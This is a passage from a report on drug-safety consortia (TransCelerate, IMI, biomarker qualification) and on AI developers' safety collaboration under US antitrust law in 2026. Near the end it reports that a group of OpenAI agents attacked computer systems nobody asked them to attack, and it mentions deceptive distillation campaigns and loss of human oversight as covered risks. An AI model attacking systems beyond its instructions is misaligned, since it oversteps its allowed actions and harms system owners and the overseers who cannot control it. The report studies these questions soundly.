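A common format also doesn't stop companies from requesting too much data. TransCelerate and researchers at Tufts University studied more than 100 protocols from 14 member companies. They found that nearly 30% of the data sites and patients had to supply did not directly inform key decisions, according to TransCelerate's *How to Lead a Moonshot Collaboration*. TransCelerate planned to publish tools in 2026 for trimming data collection, and it offers surveys that sites can use to report which parts of a protocol cause trouble, but each company still decides what data its own trials collect.

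### How rivals buy each other's drugs

A company often has to test its new drug against a comparator, a drug that doctors already prescribe. The comparator may belong to a rival that would prefer the new drug to fail. SupplyChainBrain reports that some manufacturers tried to stop competitors from getting their products for these tests. In response, specialist wholesalers bought small quantities around the world, slowly enough that the manufacturers wouldn't notice.

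Drugs bought this way might be counterfeit, and the buyer often couldn't get documents on their quality or on how long they would keep outside the recommended temperature. Since future supplies were uncertain, companies also bought more than they needed and risked having to throw the excess away. Buying up stock in one country could leave ordinary patients short of the drug. Two companies could negotiate a direct sale instead, but this took up to nine months, according to *TransCelerate Aims to Ease Trial Comparator Sourcing* (Brennan, 2013).

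TransCelerate replaced these separate negotiations with a standard contract. BioCentury's *TransCelerate other news* (2013) reported that several unnamed members signed it in July 2013. To join, a company must be a TransCelerate member, win the current members' approval and agree to provide information about its own products as well as receive it.

Ordering a competitor's drug for a trial exposes details of that trial. Suppose company A orders 10,000 vials of company B's arthritis drug, and each patient needs one vial every two weeks for a year. B can work out that about 385 patients will receive its drug. If A gives its own drug to an equal number, the trial has about 770 patients. The delivery date also suggests when the trial will start.

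Within the network, only the buyer and the manufacturer share information about a particular trial, so Company C, which also sells an arthritis drug, learns nothing about A's order. Members originally exchanged spreadsheets but later moved to software that keeps each transaction private to the companies involved, according to *TransCelerate*, an account by Pega, which makes the software.

However, B still learns about the order, and B may be the competitor A most wants to hide it from. Terry Walsh, who ran the network, told Brennan that forecasts would help the manufacturers' *commercial* units plan their supplies. A more cautious arrangement would keep those forecasts away from anyone involved in pricing or selling the drug. Walsh responded to the broader worry in an interview with World Pharmaceuticals, saying that companies publish their Phase 3 trials anyway, so rivals already know about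 them. That is a good answer for large late trials, but a weaker one when a forecast reaches the manufacturer before the trial becomes public or shows how many patients the buyer expects in each country.

Hiding the buyer from the manufacturer would require the kind of intermediary the network was meant to remove. Direct contact has practical benefits. If a clinic's refrigerator fails over a weekend, the sponsor can check the manufacturer's data and say whether the drug is still safe to use. Walsh also described how one company lost a bulk shipment after it sat on hot tarmac for two days, and another member supplied its own product instead.

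Manufacturers have reason to sell to competitors because refusing no longer blocks one that can buy from wholesalers, and because they will need other members' drugs themselves. Even so, SupplyChainBrain reports serious resistance inside the companies, and some members have stayed out. Walsh recalled early meetings where representatives sat with their arms crossed.

The trust that followed brought a different risk, that of breaking antitrust law. To illustrate the new openness, Walsh said that companies now email each other questions such as "How do you benchmark the price?" He added that they don't share secrets, and the question may only be about how to check a wholesaler's quotation. But the usual consortium rules forbid discussion of prices, so an antitrust lawyer would want to know exactly what the reply contained.

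The network has since expanded to drugs in bulk and to disguised versions of drugs and placebos, according to TransCelerate's *Comparator Network*. A manufacturer can make a placebo that looks exactly like its own product, which makes it harder for patients to guess what they are taking. SupplyChainBrain says that savings "can be enormous" but gives no figure. Walsh said that cutting costs had become less important to members than working together, so the network's success in solving a supply problem is better evidence for it than the savings are.

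### Pooling placebo data on DataCelerate

TransCelerate's members also pool data from trial patients who received a placebo or the standard treatment. This data reveals much less about a company's new drug than data from patients who took it, but it can help other companies estimate how patients will fare without a new drug, and so how many patients they need to recruit for a trial.

*Assessment of Placebo Response in Objective and Subjective Outcome Measures* used this database to compare changes in pain with changes in two blood measures of inflammation among people with rheumatoid arthritis. By October 2018 nine companies had contributed data, but only five trials met the study's requirements, and all had taken place between 2005 and 2009. Contributions were voluntary and didn't follow common rules on which trials to include. A company could leave out awkward trials, so the database can't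 be assumed to be a fair sample of all placebo patients.

The members' data-sharing projects run on a platform called DataCelerate. Companies remove details that identify patients before uploading their data. The platform then converts the data into a common format for approved users to download. To take part, a company must be a TransCelerate member and sign three agreements, covering data sharing, data processing and use of the platform. Because these settle the legal terms in advance, members don't have to negotiate each exchange separately. TransCelerate says that use of the platform more than doubled in 2025, but the growth rate alone doesn't show how widely it is used.

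### BioCelerate and the untreated rats

TransCelerate's subsidiary BioCelerate applies the same approach to animal studies. One of its projects shares data from control animals. Pognan and colleagues consider these data safe to share because nobody can link them to a particular compound.

BioCelerate has also worked with the FDA since 2018 on comparing results across studies. The FDA has more than 10,000 toxicology datasets in a standard electronic format, but companies apply the standard inconsistently, according to *sendigR*, a paper on software for analysing these datasets. For example, if one laboratory writes out the name of a rat strain and another abbreviates it, a computer may treat the two names as different strains. A second project with the FDA aims to match the terms used for injuries in animals with those used for side effects in people.

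Such data could supply virtual control groups like the ones eTRANSAFE's partners began to develop. A typical toxicology study has one control group and three groups that receive different doses. With 20 rats in each group, the study needs 80, and replacing all the controls with past results would reduce this to 60. *A practical approach for regulatory acceptance of virtual control groups* likewise estimates a reduction of up to 25% in standard studies. Keeping half of the live controls as a check would lower the reduction to 12.5%. The 25% estimate comes from research that draws on European data-sharing projects, and BioCelerate has not shown that its own pool has reduced animal numbers.

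The past animals must closely match the new ones in species, strain, age, sex, test facility and the liquid used to carry the drug. Suppose a pool contains 10,000 rats, spread evenly across two strains, two sexes, five age groups, ten facilities and five liquids. That makes 1,000 combinations with only ten rats in each, about enough for one sex in one control group.

Normal readings can also change over time. If a laboratory's untreated rats used to average 40 on a liver test but now average 46, treated rats that also average 46 will appear to have liver damage if researchers compare them with the old controls. *Changepoint detection for identifying stable time periods in historical control data* describes a way to detect such shifts so that researchers use only data from comparable years. The work is part of VICT3R, a European project funded by the Innovative Health Initiative. VICT3R has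 built its own database of control-animal data from drug companies.

### More work with regulators

TransCelerate now has 18 members. A 2025 press release gave the number as 20, so it may have lost two. Still, it has lasted 14 years, and it says most consortia struggle to survive beyond two years, often because their founding executives retire. The low cost to each member has probably helped it last.

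A growing part of TransCelerate's work depends on regulators. In 2025 it published 15 tools to help companies follow new international rules on running trials. It also talked with seven regulators about simpler ways to report individual side effects, arguing that the present system produces so much duplicate work that real dangers are harder to spot. Late that year, more than 20 research leaders from TransCelerate and its members met with more than 15 FDA staff to work through cases in which a trial might collect less safety data.

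Such meetings could spare patients needless tests, but every participating company would also save money if regulators required less. The exercise was informal and did not bind the FDA. If it leads to a proposal for weaker reporting rules, people outside the industry should be able to examine the evidence before the agency decides.

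## Measuring whether the consortia worked

People could judge a drug safety consortium by the papers its scientists publish, the tests regulators accept, the money its members save, the number of drugs that fail late because of toxicity, or the number of patients harmed. Papers and accepted tests are easy to count, so most evaluations focus on them. Savings are harder to establish because nobody knows what members would otherwise have spent. Late failures and patient harm matter most, but changes in either are very hard to attribute to a consortium.

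Between 1976 and 2007, 28 drugs left the US market for safety reasons, or fewer than one a year. If a consortium's tests had prevented one in five of these withdrawals, there would have been about one fewer every six years, and nobody could have distinguished that from chance. The number of withdrawals also depends on how many new drugs regulators approve and how quickly doctors report problems.

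In a 2013 review, Mittleman, Neil and Cutcher-Gershenfeld asked how well precompetitive consortia in biomedicine were doing. Ten years later, Barrett was still asking what good metrics would be.

### Papers and citations

IHI, the successor to IMI, pays for a regular count of the papers from both. The sixteenth, Nature Research Intelligence's *Bibliometric Analysis of Ongoing Projects* (2025), lists 14,573 IMI publications since 2010. To compare papers from different fields, it divides each paper's citations by the average for papers of the same type, year and subject. IMI papers score 2.2 on average, compared with 1.20 for papers from the EU and Britain. Of ten other research funders, only Britain's Medical Research Council (2.31) and the Wellcome Trust (2.30) scored higher.

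Collaboration between companies may explain little of the high score. IMI papers with authors from more than five countries average 3.90, while those from a single country average 1.58. IMI2 required every project to include at least three countries, so its papers would probably have scored well whatever the companies contributed.

The EU's ordinary research programmes make a fairer comparison. Papers from the first IMI scored 2.03, against 2.00 for the EU programme that ran alongside it. IMI2's papers scored 2.36, against 1.79 for Horizon 2020. The first partnership therefore did hardly better than ordinary grants by this measure, and the second did considerably better. (The ordinary programmes also fund single teams, which puts them at a disadvantage.)

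IMI's former head, Michel Goldman, has said that bibliometrics do not properly reflect the participants' interests, according to Science|Business. A company that drops a compound after searching eTOX may save millions but has no reason to write a paper about the decision.

### What the official evaluations counted

Experts appointed by the Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) wrote its *Socio-economic Impact Assessment of IMI* (2016), which covers nine completed projects. The projects spent €217.6 million and produced 546 papers, according to Research Professional News' *EU medicines initiative assessed* (2016). The experts reported that each euro of EU money brought in €1.64 from industry.

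Evaluators call this ratio leverage, and it is easy to misread. The consultancy Prognos calculated it for the whole of IMI2 in the European Commission's *Interim evaluation of the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI)* (2024), which is also the final evaluation of IMI2. Projects cost €2,955 million, of which the EU paid €1,452 million, so the ratio was

(2,955 − 1,452) ÷ 1,452 = 1.035.

Prognos points out that the partnership's design determined this result, because the two sides had agreed to contribute equal amounts. The ratio would have been about 1 even if the companies had planned to spend their entire share on the same research without the partnership.

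Prognos also compared IMI2 with its own targets:

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and processes in use by companies in the projects | 50 | 524 |
| Publications | 1,500 | 2,167 |
| New ways of classifying diseases or patients | 30 | 46 |
| Completed regulatory procedures | 12 | 24 |
| Projects whose results outsiders can use | 50% | 58.3% |
| Projects involving patients' or health professionals' groups | 80% | 63.1% |
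| Small firms' share of participations | 20% | 16.1% |
| Contributions from outside the drug industry's federation | €300m | €270m |

A target that a programme beats more than tenfold was probably too low. In the count of tools, one that a company tried once also counts the same as one that changed how the company tests every drug. The 24 regulatory procedures include ten favourable opinions on new methods, which are a real achievement, but also two letters of support and two applications that had no outcome yet.

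Prognos interviewed 20 people: four from the programme's staff, six from its partners, two government representatives and eight from funded projects. These people can say whether meetings were useful or contracts took too long. But most of them have reasons to want the programme to continue, and the sample had no category for companies that had left or refused to join. A survey of current members would have the same weakness. Barrett argues that collaboration can be worthwhile even if its results disappoint, because people from different companies learn to work together. That may be true, but almost any consortium would count as a success by that measure.

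The Commission paid for the evaluation and was also a partner in IMI2, but Prognos still reported the missed targets. The evaluation does not compare IMI2 with similar research outside the partnership, which would show what difference the partnership made.

There is little evidence of benefits to patients. The official interim evaluation of 2017 found only limited examples of IMI shortening drug development or bringing safer and more effective treatments to patients. Corporate Europe Observatory (2020) used such findings to argue that the public had got too little for its money. The 2024 evaluation gives a stronger example, an Ebola vaccine that IMI projects helped to test and regulators later authorised. The benefit is clear, but it came from developing a product in an emergency, so it provides little evidence about the value of shared safety tests.

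### Counting qualified biomarkers

Qualification is a better measure than publication because someone outside the consortium has to accept the evidence. In *Hurry Up and Wait*, Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's records up to July 2025 and found that the agency had accepted 61 biomarker projects into its qualification programme and qualified eight. Thirty had not got past the first stage, the letter of intent.

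Safety biomarker projects ended in qualification more often than the others, at four of 18 (22%) compared with four of 43 (9%), although with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

The FDA aims to review a letter of intent in three months and a qualification plan in six, but the median times were six and 14 months. Letter reviews had become slower, with a median of 13.4 months for the 12 letters that arrived after the agency published its final guidance in 2020. Applicants took a median of 32 months to write a plan after the FDA accepted their letter.

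All five authors work for Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that wants more money for the programme. But their figures come from a public database, and the FDA's own count is consistent with them. The agency qualified three more biomarkers in November and December 2025, its first since 2018 (AgencyIQ, *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers*). That brought the total to 11 (FDA, 2026), five of them for safety. The total was still 11 at the end of July 2026, according to *FDA Updates DDT Metrics* (Singh Deo, 2026).

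The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium contributed to at least three of the five safety qualifications: the rat kidney markers, the human kidney score and the liver marker GLDH. This is probably the best evidence that safety consortia achieve something. This evidence is flawed, though, because a single company has little reason to apply for qualification when it can ask the FDA to accept a marker for its own drug and leave qualifying the marker for general use to somebody else.

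### Where seven years went

The GLDH application shows how much of the delay is due to the FDA. The dates come from the FDA's *Transition Summary Response Letter* (2018), the FDA's *Qualification Plan Determination* (2020) and the FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025):

| Step | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| FDA reviews the consortium's summary | May to October 2018 | 5 |
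| Consortium prepares its plan | October 2018 to November 2019 | 13 |
| FDA reviews the plan | November 2019 to May 2020 | 6 |
| Consortium prepares the full evidence | May 2020 to December 2023 | 43 |
| FDA reviews the evidence | December 2023 to November 2025 | 23 |

The FDA accounts for 34 of the 90 months and the consortium for 56. The split is approximate because the final package was numbered as a second version, so the FDA may have had an earlier one for part of the 43 months.

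Some of this time was well spent. In 2018 the consortium wanted to use GLDH in healthy people and patients of all kinds, at every stage of drug development. The FDA replied that the marker might not distinguish a new drug injury from an existing liver disease that was getting worse. It also objected that the consortium had cut its main study from 400 people per group to 200, that all the studies would take place at one university, and that some expected values in a laboratory table had changed without explanation. The FDA eventually qualified the marker for people whose ordinary liver tests are high because of muscle damage, a much narrower claim with better support. The 23 months of final review are harder to defend, because the FDA's target is ten months.

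A low count of qualified biomarkers also understates how often companies use new ones. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) describes how a company can get a marker accepted for one drug, often faster and without publishing its data. But other companies may then have to prove the same thing again. The paper attributes the small number of qualified markers partly to the free-rider problem. The paper's working group included staff from drug companies, C-Path and the foundation that runs the Biomarkers Consortium, all of which would gain from an easier process. The next agreement on the fees drug companies pay the FDA could give the program more staff and money, according to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*.

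Qualification is still only a step towards use. *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?* (Yang, Bousnina and colleagues, 2025) studied a sister programme for measures of how patients feel and function, such as questionnaires. The FDA had qualified seven of 86 measures. Pagliarulo (2025) notes in *Sluggish biomarker program offers FDA opportunity for reform* that only three of the seven had helped the agency weigh a new medicine's benefits against its risks. Yang, Bousnina and colleagues work for the drug company Genentech, which has an interest in faster reviews, but they were right to ask whether qualified measures are used, and someone should ask the same about safety biomarkers.

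### Lapsed databases, overlap and members who hold back

Critics say that consortia build databases and then let them decay when the grant ends. IHI now requires project teams to do their best to keep products and services from clinical studies available for four years afterwards, and it lets companies count some of the upkeep towards their contribution. Some IMI projects have set up foundations to carry on their work, including a network for testing medicines in children. These are sensible measures, but nobody seems to publish how many IMI databases still work. An evaluator could find out in a few days by trying to open them all. The 58.3% in the table doesn't answer this, because it refers to projects whose results outsiders could use, with or without a fee, and a database that met that standard in its final year could be gone a year later.

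Consortia also overlap. eTRANSAFE, BioCelerate and VICT3R have all pooled data on untreated laboratory animals, often from the same large companies, and each has had to agree on formats and contracts. The best argument for overlap is that a second group can check the first one's work, but storing the same animal data in three databases doesn't provide that check. An IMI autism project and an American consortium did provide it for a marker based on brain activity. The IMI project reproduced its result in a separate group of young people, and the two then sent their data to the European and American regulators in parallel.

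Overlap between consortia also inflates their combined record. C-Path lists the 2018 kidney score among its safety consortium's achievements, and the Biomarkers Consortium can fairly list it too, so adding up the two lists would count one test twice.

Another worry is that some members take more than they give. Sarntivijai and colleagues respond by citing UK Biobank, a large British health database, as proof that sharing can benefit everyone. The example isn't very reassuring, because UK Biobank's data come from volunteers who don't compete with one another. Published figures can't show which companies hold back. Prognos reports that Sanofi took part in IMI2 projects 56 times, Pfizer 54 times and Roche 28 times, but a company can join a project and contribute very little. An honest broker could measure contributions better, since it knows how many reports each company has donated and, if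 searches run on its own system, how many searches each has made.

### Did fewer drugs fail because of toxicity?

The published figures don't show a clear change in how often drugs fail because of toxicity. Four large companies dropped 59% of their failed compounds for safety reasons before human trials between 2000 and 2010. Safety also accounted for about 30% of the failures in human trials between 2010 and 2017 reported by Sun and colleagues. These percentages cover different stages of development, so the lower one doesn't show that toxicity became less common. The overall failure rate has risen since the 1980s.

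Even a consistent series would be weak evidence, because toxicity's share of failures also depends on how many drugs fail for other reasons. Suppose that 90 of every 100 drugs fail in human trials, 30 because of toxicity and 45 because they don't work. Toxicity then causes a third of the failures. If companies choose better targets and only 25 drugs fail for lack of effect, toxicity causes 30 of 70 failures, or 43%, even though the number of toxic drugs hasn't changed.

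Better safety tests can also move the figures in either direction. A more sensitive test in rats shifts failures from human trials to the laboratory, so preclinical toxicity appears to get worse while the company saves money. A good marker for human volunteers lets a company continue with drugs it would once have abandoned. Some of those drugs will later turn out to be toxic, adding to the failures in human trials even if the others reach patients.

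The likely effect of any one consortium is also too small to detect. Suppose a kidney marker prevents one in 20 toxicity failures, which would be an impressive result for a single test. If toxicity used to cause 30 of every 100 failures, it would now cause 28.5 of 98.5, so its share would fall from 30% to 28.9%. Researchers would need about 28,700 failed drugs from before the marker and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual level of statistical significance. By comparison, the 59% figure above comes from 356 compounds. Drugs also take 10 to 15 years to develop, so many of those that companies first tested with the 2018 kidney score are probably still in development.

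### What would the companies have done alone?

None of the counts above measures the consortium's value, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. This is the most serious gap in the evidence. Merck and Novartis had already done most of the work on the rat kidney markers before they shared it, so they might have persuaded the FDA by themselves a few years later. They might equally have kept the results private.

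Comparing members with non-members doesn't help much in measuring a consortium's effect, because members tend to be larger and richer, and outsiders can use a qualified test as soon as it exists. The more widely a consortium's work spreads, the smaller the difference between the two groups, so a very successful consortium could appear to have had no effect.

IMI could have made a better comparison. Independent experts ranked the university teams that competed for each topic, so an evaluator could follow the teams that came a close second and see what they achieved with other money. This would show what IMI funding did for universities. It wouldn't work for the companies, which had their places before the competition began.

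A new data consortium could test whether its database helps by choosing at random which of its members' compounds toxicologists may look up first. It can't serve every project at once while the database is still being built. Suppose 13 companies each enter 24 compounds, and toxicologists can consult the database for half of them before animal testing. If 40% of the other compounds fail those tests, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25%, but a lower chance of detecting a much smaller fall. The broker should still warn companies of any serious danger, whichever group the compound is in. Companies may dislike delaying access for some compounds, although nobody will know at that stage whether the database is useful.

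A consortium that wants to be able to answer the question later should record these things from its first day:

- what each member says it would do without the consortium, by what date and at what cost, written down before work starts and held by the broker
- what each member contributes and how often it uses the shared results
- every decision in which a company used a shared test or database, what it would otherwise have decided, and whether the result later proved right, including the cases in which it was misleading
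- how well each test predicts injuries when the predictions are on file before anyone knows the outcome
- the date of every submission and reply, so that delays by the regulator and by the members can be told apart
- who still uses the results one, three and five years after the funding ends, and what the upkeep costs

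## What rival AI developers already do together, and the law they face in 2026

Drug companies pooled animal studies, checked kidney tests and simplified their trials without any exemption from antitrust law. AI developers do much less together, and several say the law is one reason. In the debate that followed in 2026, people often confused joint safety research, such as developers testing each other's models, with agreements between rivals to develop or release new models more slowly. American courts would probably judge the research much as they judge a drug safety consortium. But a joint slowdown resembles an agreement to limit output, which courts traditionally condemn whatever the companies' reasons.

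### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the closest thing AI developers have to a standing consortium. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the Forum has organised a series of information exchanges among them. Neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member.

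Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, has told Congress how antitrust worries limit the Forum's discussions. He gave the example of distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese developers have used deceptive methods to collect answers from American models on an industrial scale. They then release the resulting models for anyone to download, without the filters and monitoring that help prevent misuse of the American ones. Meserole said that American models were once 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones, and that distillation had helped cut this lead to between four and six months.

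A developer may not recognise such a campaign from its own records. Suppose somebody opens 300 accounts, 100 with each of three developers, and divides the questions among them. Each developer sees 100 fairly ordinary-looking accounts, and the pattern appears only when the three compare records. They could do this without discussing prices or future products, by sharing account details, network addresses and "hashed" questions, which are codes that show whether two companies received the same question without revealing its text.

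Even so, Meserole said that the members had been cautious about discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". The distinction makes some legal sense, because identifying a campaign requires exchanging information, while countering it might mean agreeing to cut off the same customers, which could look like a boycott. A drug consortium would normally discuss a delicate subject within a written scope and with a lawyer present, but the Forum's members seem to have avoided this one.

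### Testing each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, in what was described as the first exercise of its kind. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that they used publicly released models. This kept the legal risk low, because neither company had to reveal a future product. For the same reason, toxicologists at rival companies can discuss a published study of a marketed drug.

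Testing only released models also made the exercise less useful, since a fault in a released model may already have harmed somebody. Felstead suggests the companies may have avoided unreleased models because they feared regulators. But a developer also has a commercial reason to keep its main rival from studying its next product, so the choice of models doesn't show which worry mattered more.

The cooperation had widened by 15 September 2026, when OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he compared this to the way airlines help each other with safety, and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. In his reported remarks, he did not say whether the three companies were discussing research, common standards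 or the pace of development, and the legal risk depends largely on which of these they discussed.

### Why a slowdown differs from research

Felstead lists six kinds of joint safety work. Under the rules that apply to drug consortia, each would raise a different antitrust worry:

| Joint work | What the developers would do | Main antitrust worry |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Design common evaluations and try them on one another's models | Access to an unreleased model reveals product plans |
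| **Incident sharing** | Tell one another about accidents and near misses | A report may show what a rival is building |
| **Sharing methods** | Exchange safety techniques and ways to measure them | Some techniques may also improve the product |
| **Pooled computing** | Share machines for intensive safety tests | Members may learn one another's costs and capacity |
| **Standards** | Agree on how to evaluate and manage models | Large developers may write rules that small ones can't afford to meet |
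| **Pauses** | Stop developing a type of model after a test finds a danger | Customers get fewer products, or get them later |

A consortium can reduce the first five worries with the usual precautions, such as a narrow scope, an honest broker and open membership. These precautions don't solve the problem with a pause, because its purpose is to hold back products. Suppose three developers each release an improved model every four months, so customers get nine a year. If they agree to wait six months between releases, customers get six. That is much like three manufacturers agreeing to cut production by a third, which would normally be illegal per se.

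The most developed plan for a joint pause comes from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves:

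- If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, there is little risk, because antitrust law requires an agreement.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the plan is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- If the developers sign an agreement with one another, a court may well treat it as illegal per se.

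Written commitments, inspections and penalties help a pause work because they make a developer more confident that the others will cooperate (the *p* in the formula from Askell and colleagues). They would also prove an agreement in court, because they give a plaintiff a detailed record of what the rivals promised each other.

Good intentions may not be a defence. An American engineering association once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. Felstead's argument is reasonable, but a company's lawyers can't count on it. A drug safety consortium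 doesn't need it, because better safety tests are an ordinary benefit that competition law already recognises.

Some proposals combine research with delayed releases. A recent executive order calls for developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before release. Suppose three developers think the government needs 90 days, but each fears losing customers if it waits alone. Agreeing to wait together would allow much better testing, but it would also delay all their new models by another 60 days. An article in Just Security predicts that antitrust fears will prevent such an agreement, even though the public might benefit.

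### The agencies' inquiry and the Schiff–Banks bill

Early in 2026 the two federal antitrust agencies began asking for views on how to replace their withdrawn guidelines on collaboration. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several others urged them to cover AI safety in the new guidelines. None seem to have appeared by mid-November, when antitrust experts were still asking for them.

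Advocates of guidance often point to cybersecurity. In April 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Such a statement doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, so some doubt remained, and Congress passed an explicit exemption in December 2015.

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, want similar protection for AI. With two members of the House, they introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. Just Security describes the six kinds of risk it covers:

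- theft or military use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, including by distillation, where it seriously threatens national security
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or switch it off
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the dangers above
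- weak security that creates one of those dangers, or unauthorised access directed by one of the four countries

Developers could share information about these risks, help one another reduce them, and agree to delay developing or releasing a model. The bill therefore covers both joint research and joint slowdowns, although its supporters' most persuasive examples mostly involve sharing information.

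A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. It would also need to have internal controls on how its staff used what they learned, and to notify the Department of Justice (DOJ) before taking part in a coordinated delay. The DOJ could ask a court to stop conduct that broke antitrust law. A court could also stop a good-faith project if it was likely to make the danger worse.

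These safeguards are so strict that the bill might reassure companies less than its supporters hope. Developers want to stop distillation partly because they lose customers to it, so a plaintiff could argue that safety was not their only purpose. The company would then have to prove its motives in court, which is the kind of case its lawyers wanted to avoid. The bill's list of risks is also narrow, so a joint study of why chatbots flatter their users would probably fall outside it and have to rely on ordinary antitrust law, as drug consortia do.

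The Just Security article was written by people who had drafted their own earlier proposal and advised the bill's sponsors, so its confident claim that nobody could abuse the bill deserves some caution.

The bill does not appear to have become law, and its progress is unclear. In mid-September Claims Journal reported, citing one unnamed person, that the annual defense bill now included it, but called the odds of any AI proposal passing in 2026 slim. Two days later Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators "had secured" the exemption earlier in the year, which suggests it later ran into trouble.

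### Amodei's essay and the Buist lawsuit

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was increasingly building its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
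2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Antitrust law is mainly a problem for the second step. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging". He wanted the US government to mediate or at least issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but said two days later that his company didn't need to wait for an exemption. Lehane disclosed the talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind the next day.

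On 18 September four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of subscriptions. They do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

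The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* rely on public statements and press reports instead of leaked documents. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains how they infer an agreement from these sources. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, the other executives' replies as the acceptance, and Lehane's disclosure as the confirmation. They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was risky. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

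The companies can answer that supporting an idea in public is not the same as agreeing to carry it out. In his reply, Altman endorsed safety requirements but set no date or limit for any model. Companies may also respond to the same danger independently, which is legal. The plaintiffs' case would be much stronger if evidence showed that the companies had discussed release dates in their private talks.

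The plaintiffs are asking for triple damages. If 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a jury decides that a slowdown made the service worth 5% less for a year, each subscriber has lost $12. The total is $120 million, or $360 million after tripling. Some drug consortia avoid the risk of triple damages by filing a notice under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, but that would not help here because, as Felstead points out, the Act excludes agreements to restrict output.

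The suit may also discourage joint research unrelated to a slowdown. If asking for legal clarity can count as evidence of guilt, a cautious lawyer may advise a developer not to ask.

### How officials responded

Most officials who commented publicly were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said on 15 September that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He feared that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing ones stop competing. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche declined to prejudge the question before consulting the rest of the administration. President Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax".

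According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a *broad* exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That is a much larger request than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay, and it makes the administration's suspicion easier to understand. (A moat, in business slang, is anything that protects a company from competitors.)

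The European Union's competition chief said that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Askell and colleagues argued the opposite in 2019, worrying that racing developers would neglect safety. Either can be right, depending on whether customers notice a safety failure and switch products. Customers can notice a chatbot that gives dangerous advice but are unlikely to notice that a developer skipped a test for biological weapons. The same article reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

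Ferguson is suspicious of an exemption, but he may still support clearer rules. He voted against withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024, and the agencies could publish new ones without Congress.

### The arguments over an exemption

Supporters of an exemption say existing procedures are too slow for AI. A researcher who discovers a way around one model's safeguards may want to warn other developers that afternoon, while a DOJ business review often takes months. The notice procedure that some drug consortia used is designed for formal joint ventures, not quick calls between researchers. Small companies may not have the lawyers to work out what is allowed.

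This is a good argument for protecting urgent warnings. It is weaker for exempting a consortium, because companies need months to set up joint research anyway and can seek legal advice or a business review in the meantime. The DOJ can also move quickly when it wants to. It cleared the exchange between makers of COVID-19 antibodies in eight days. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the waiver argument suggests.

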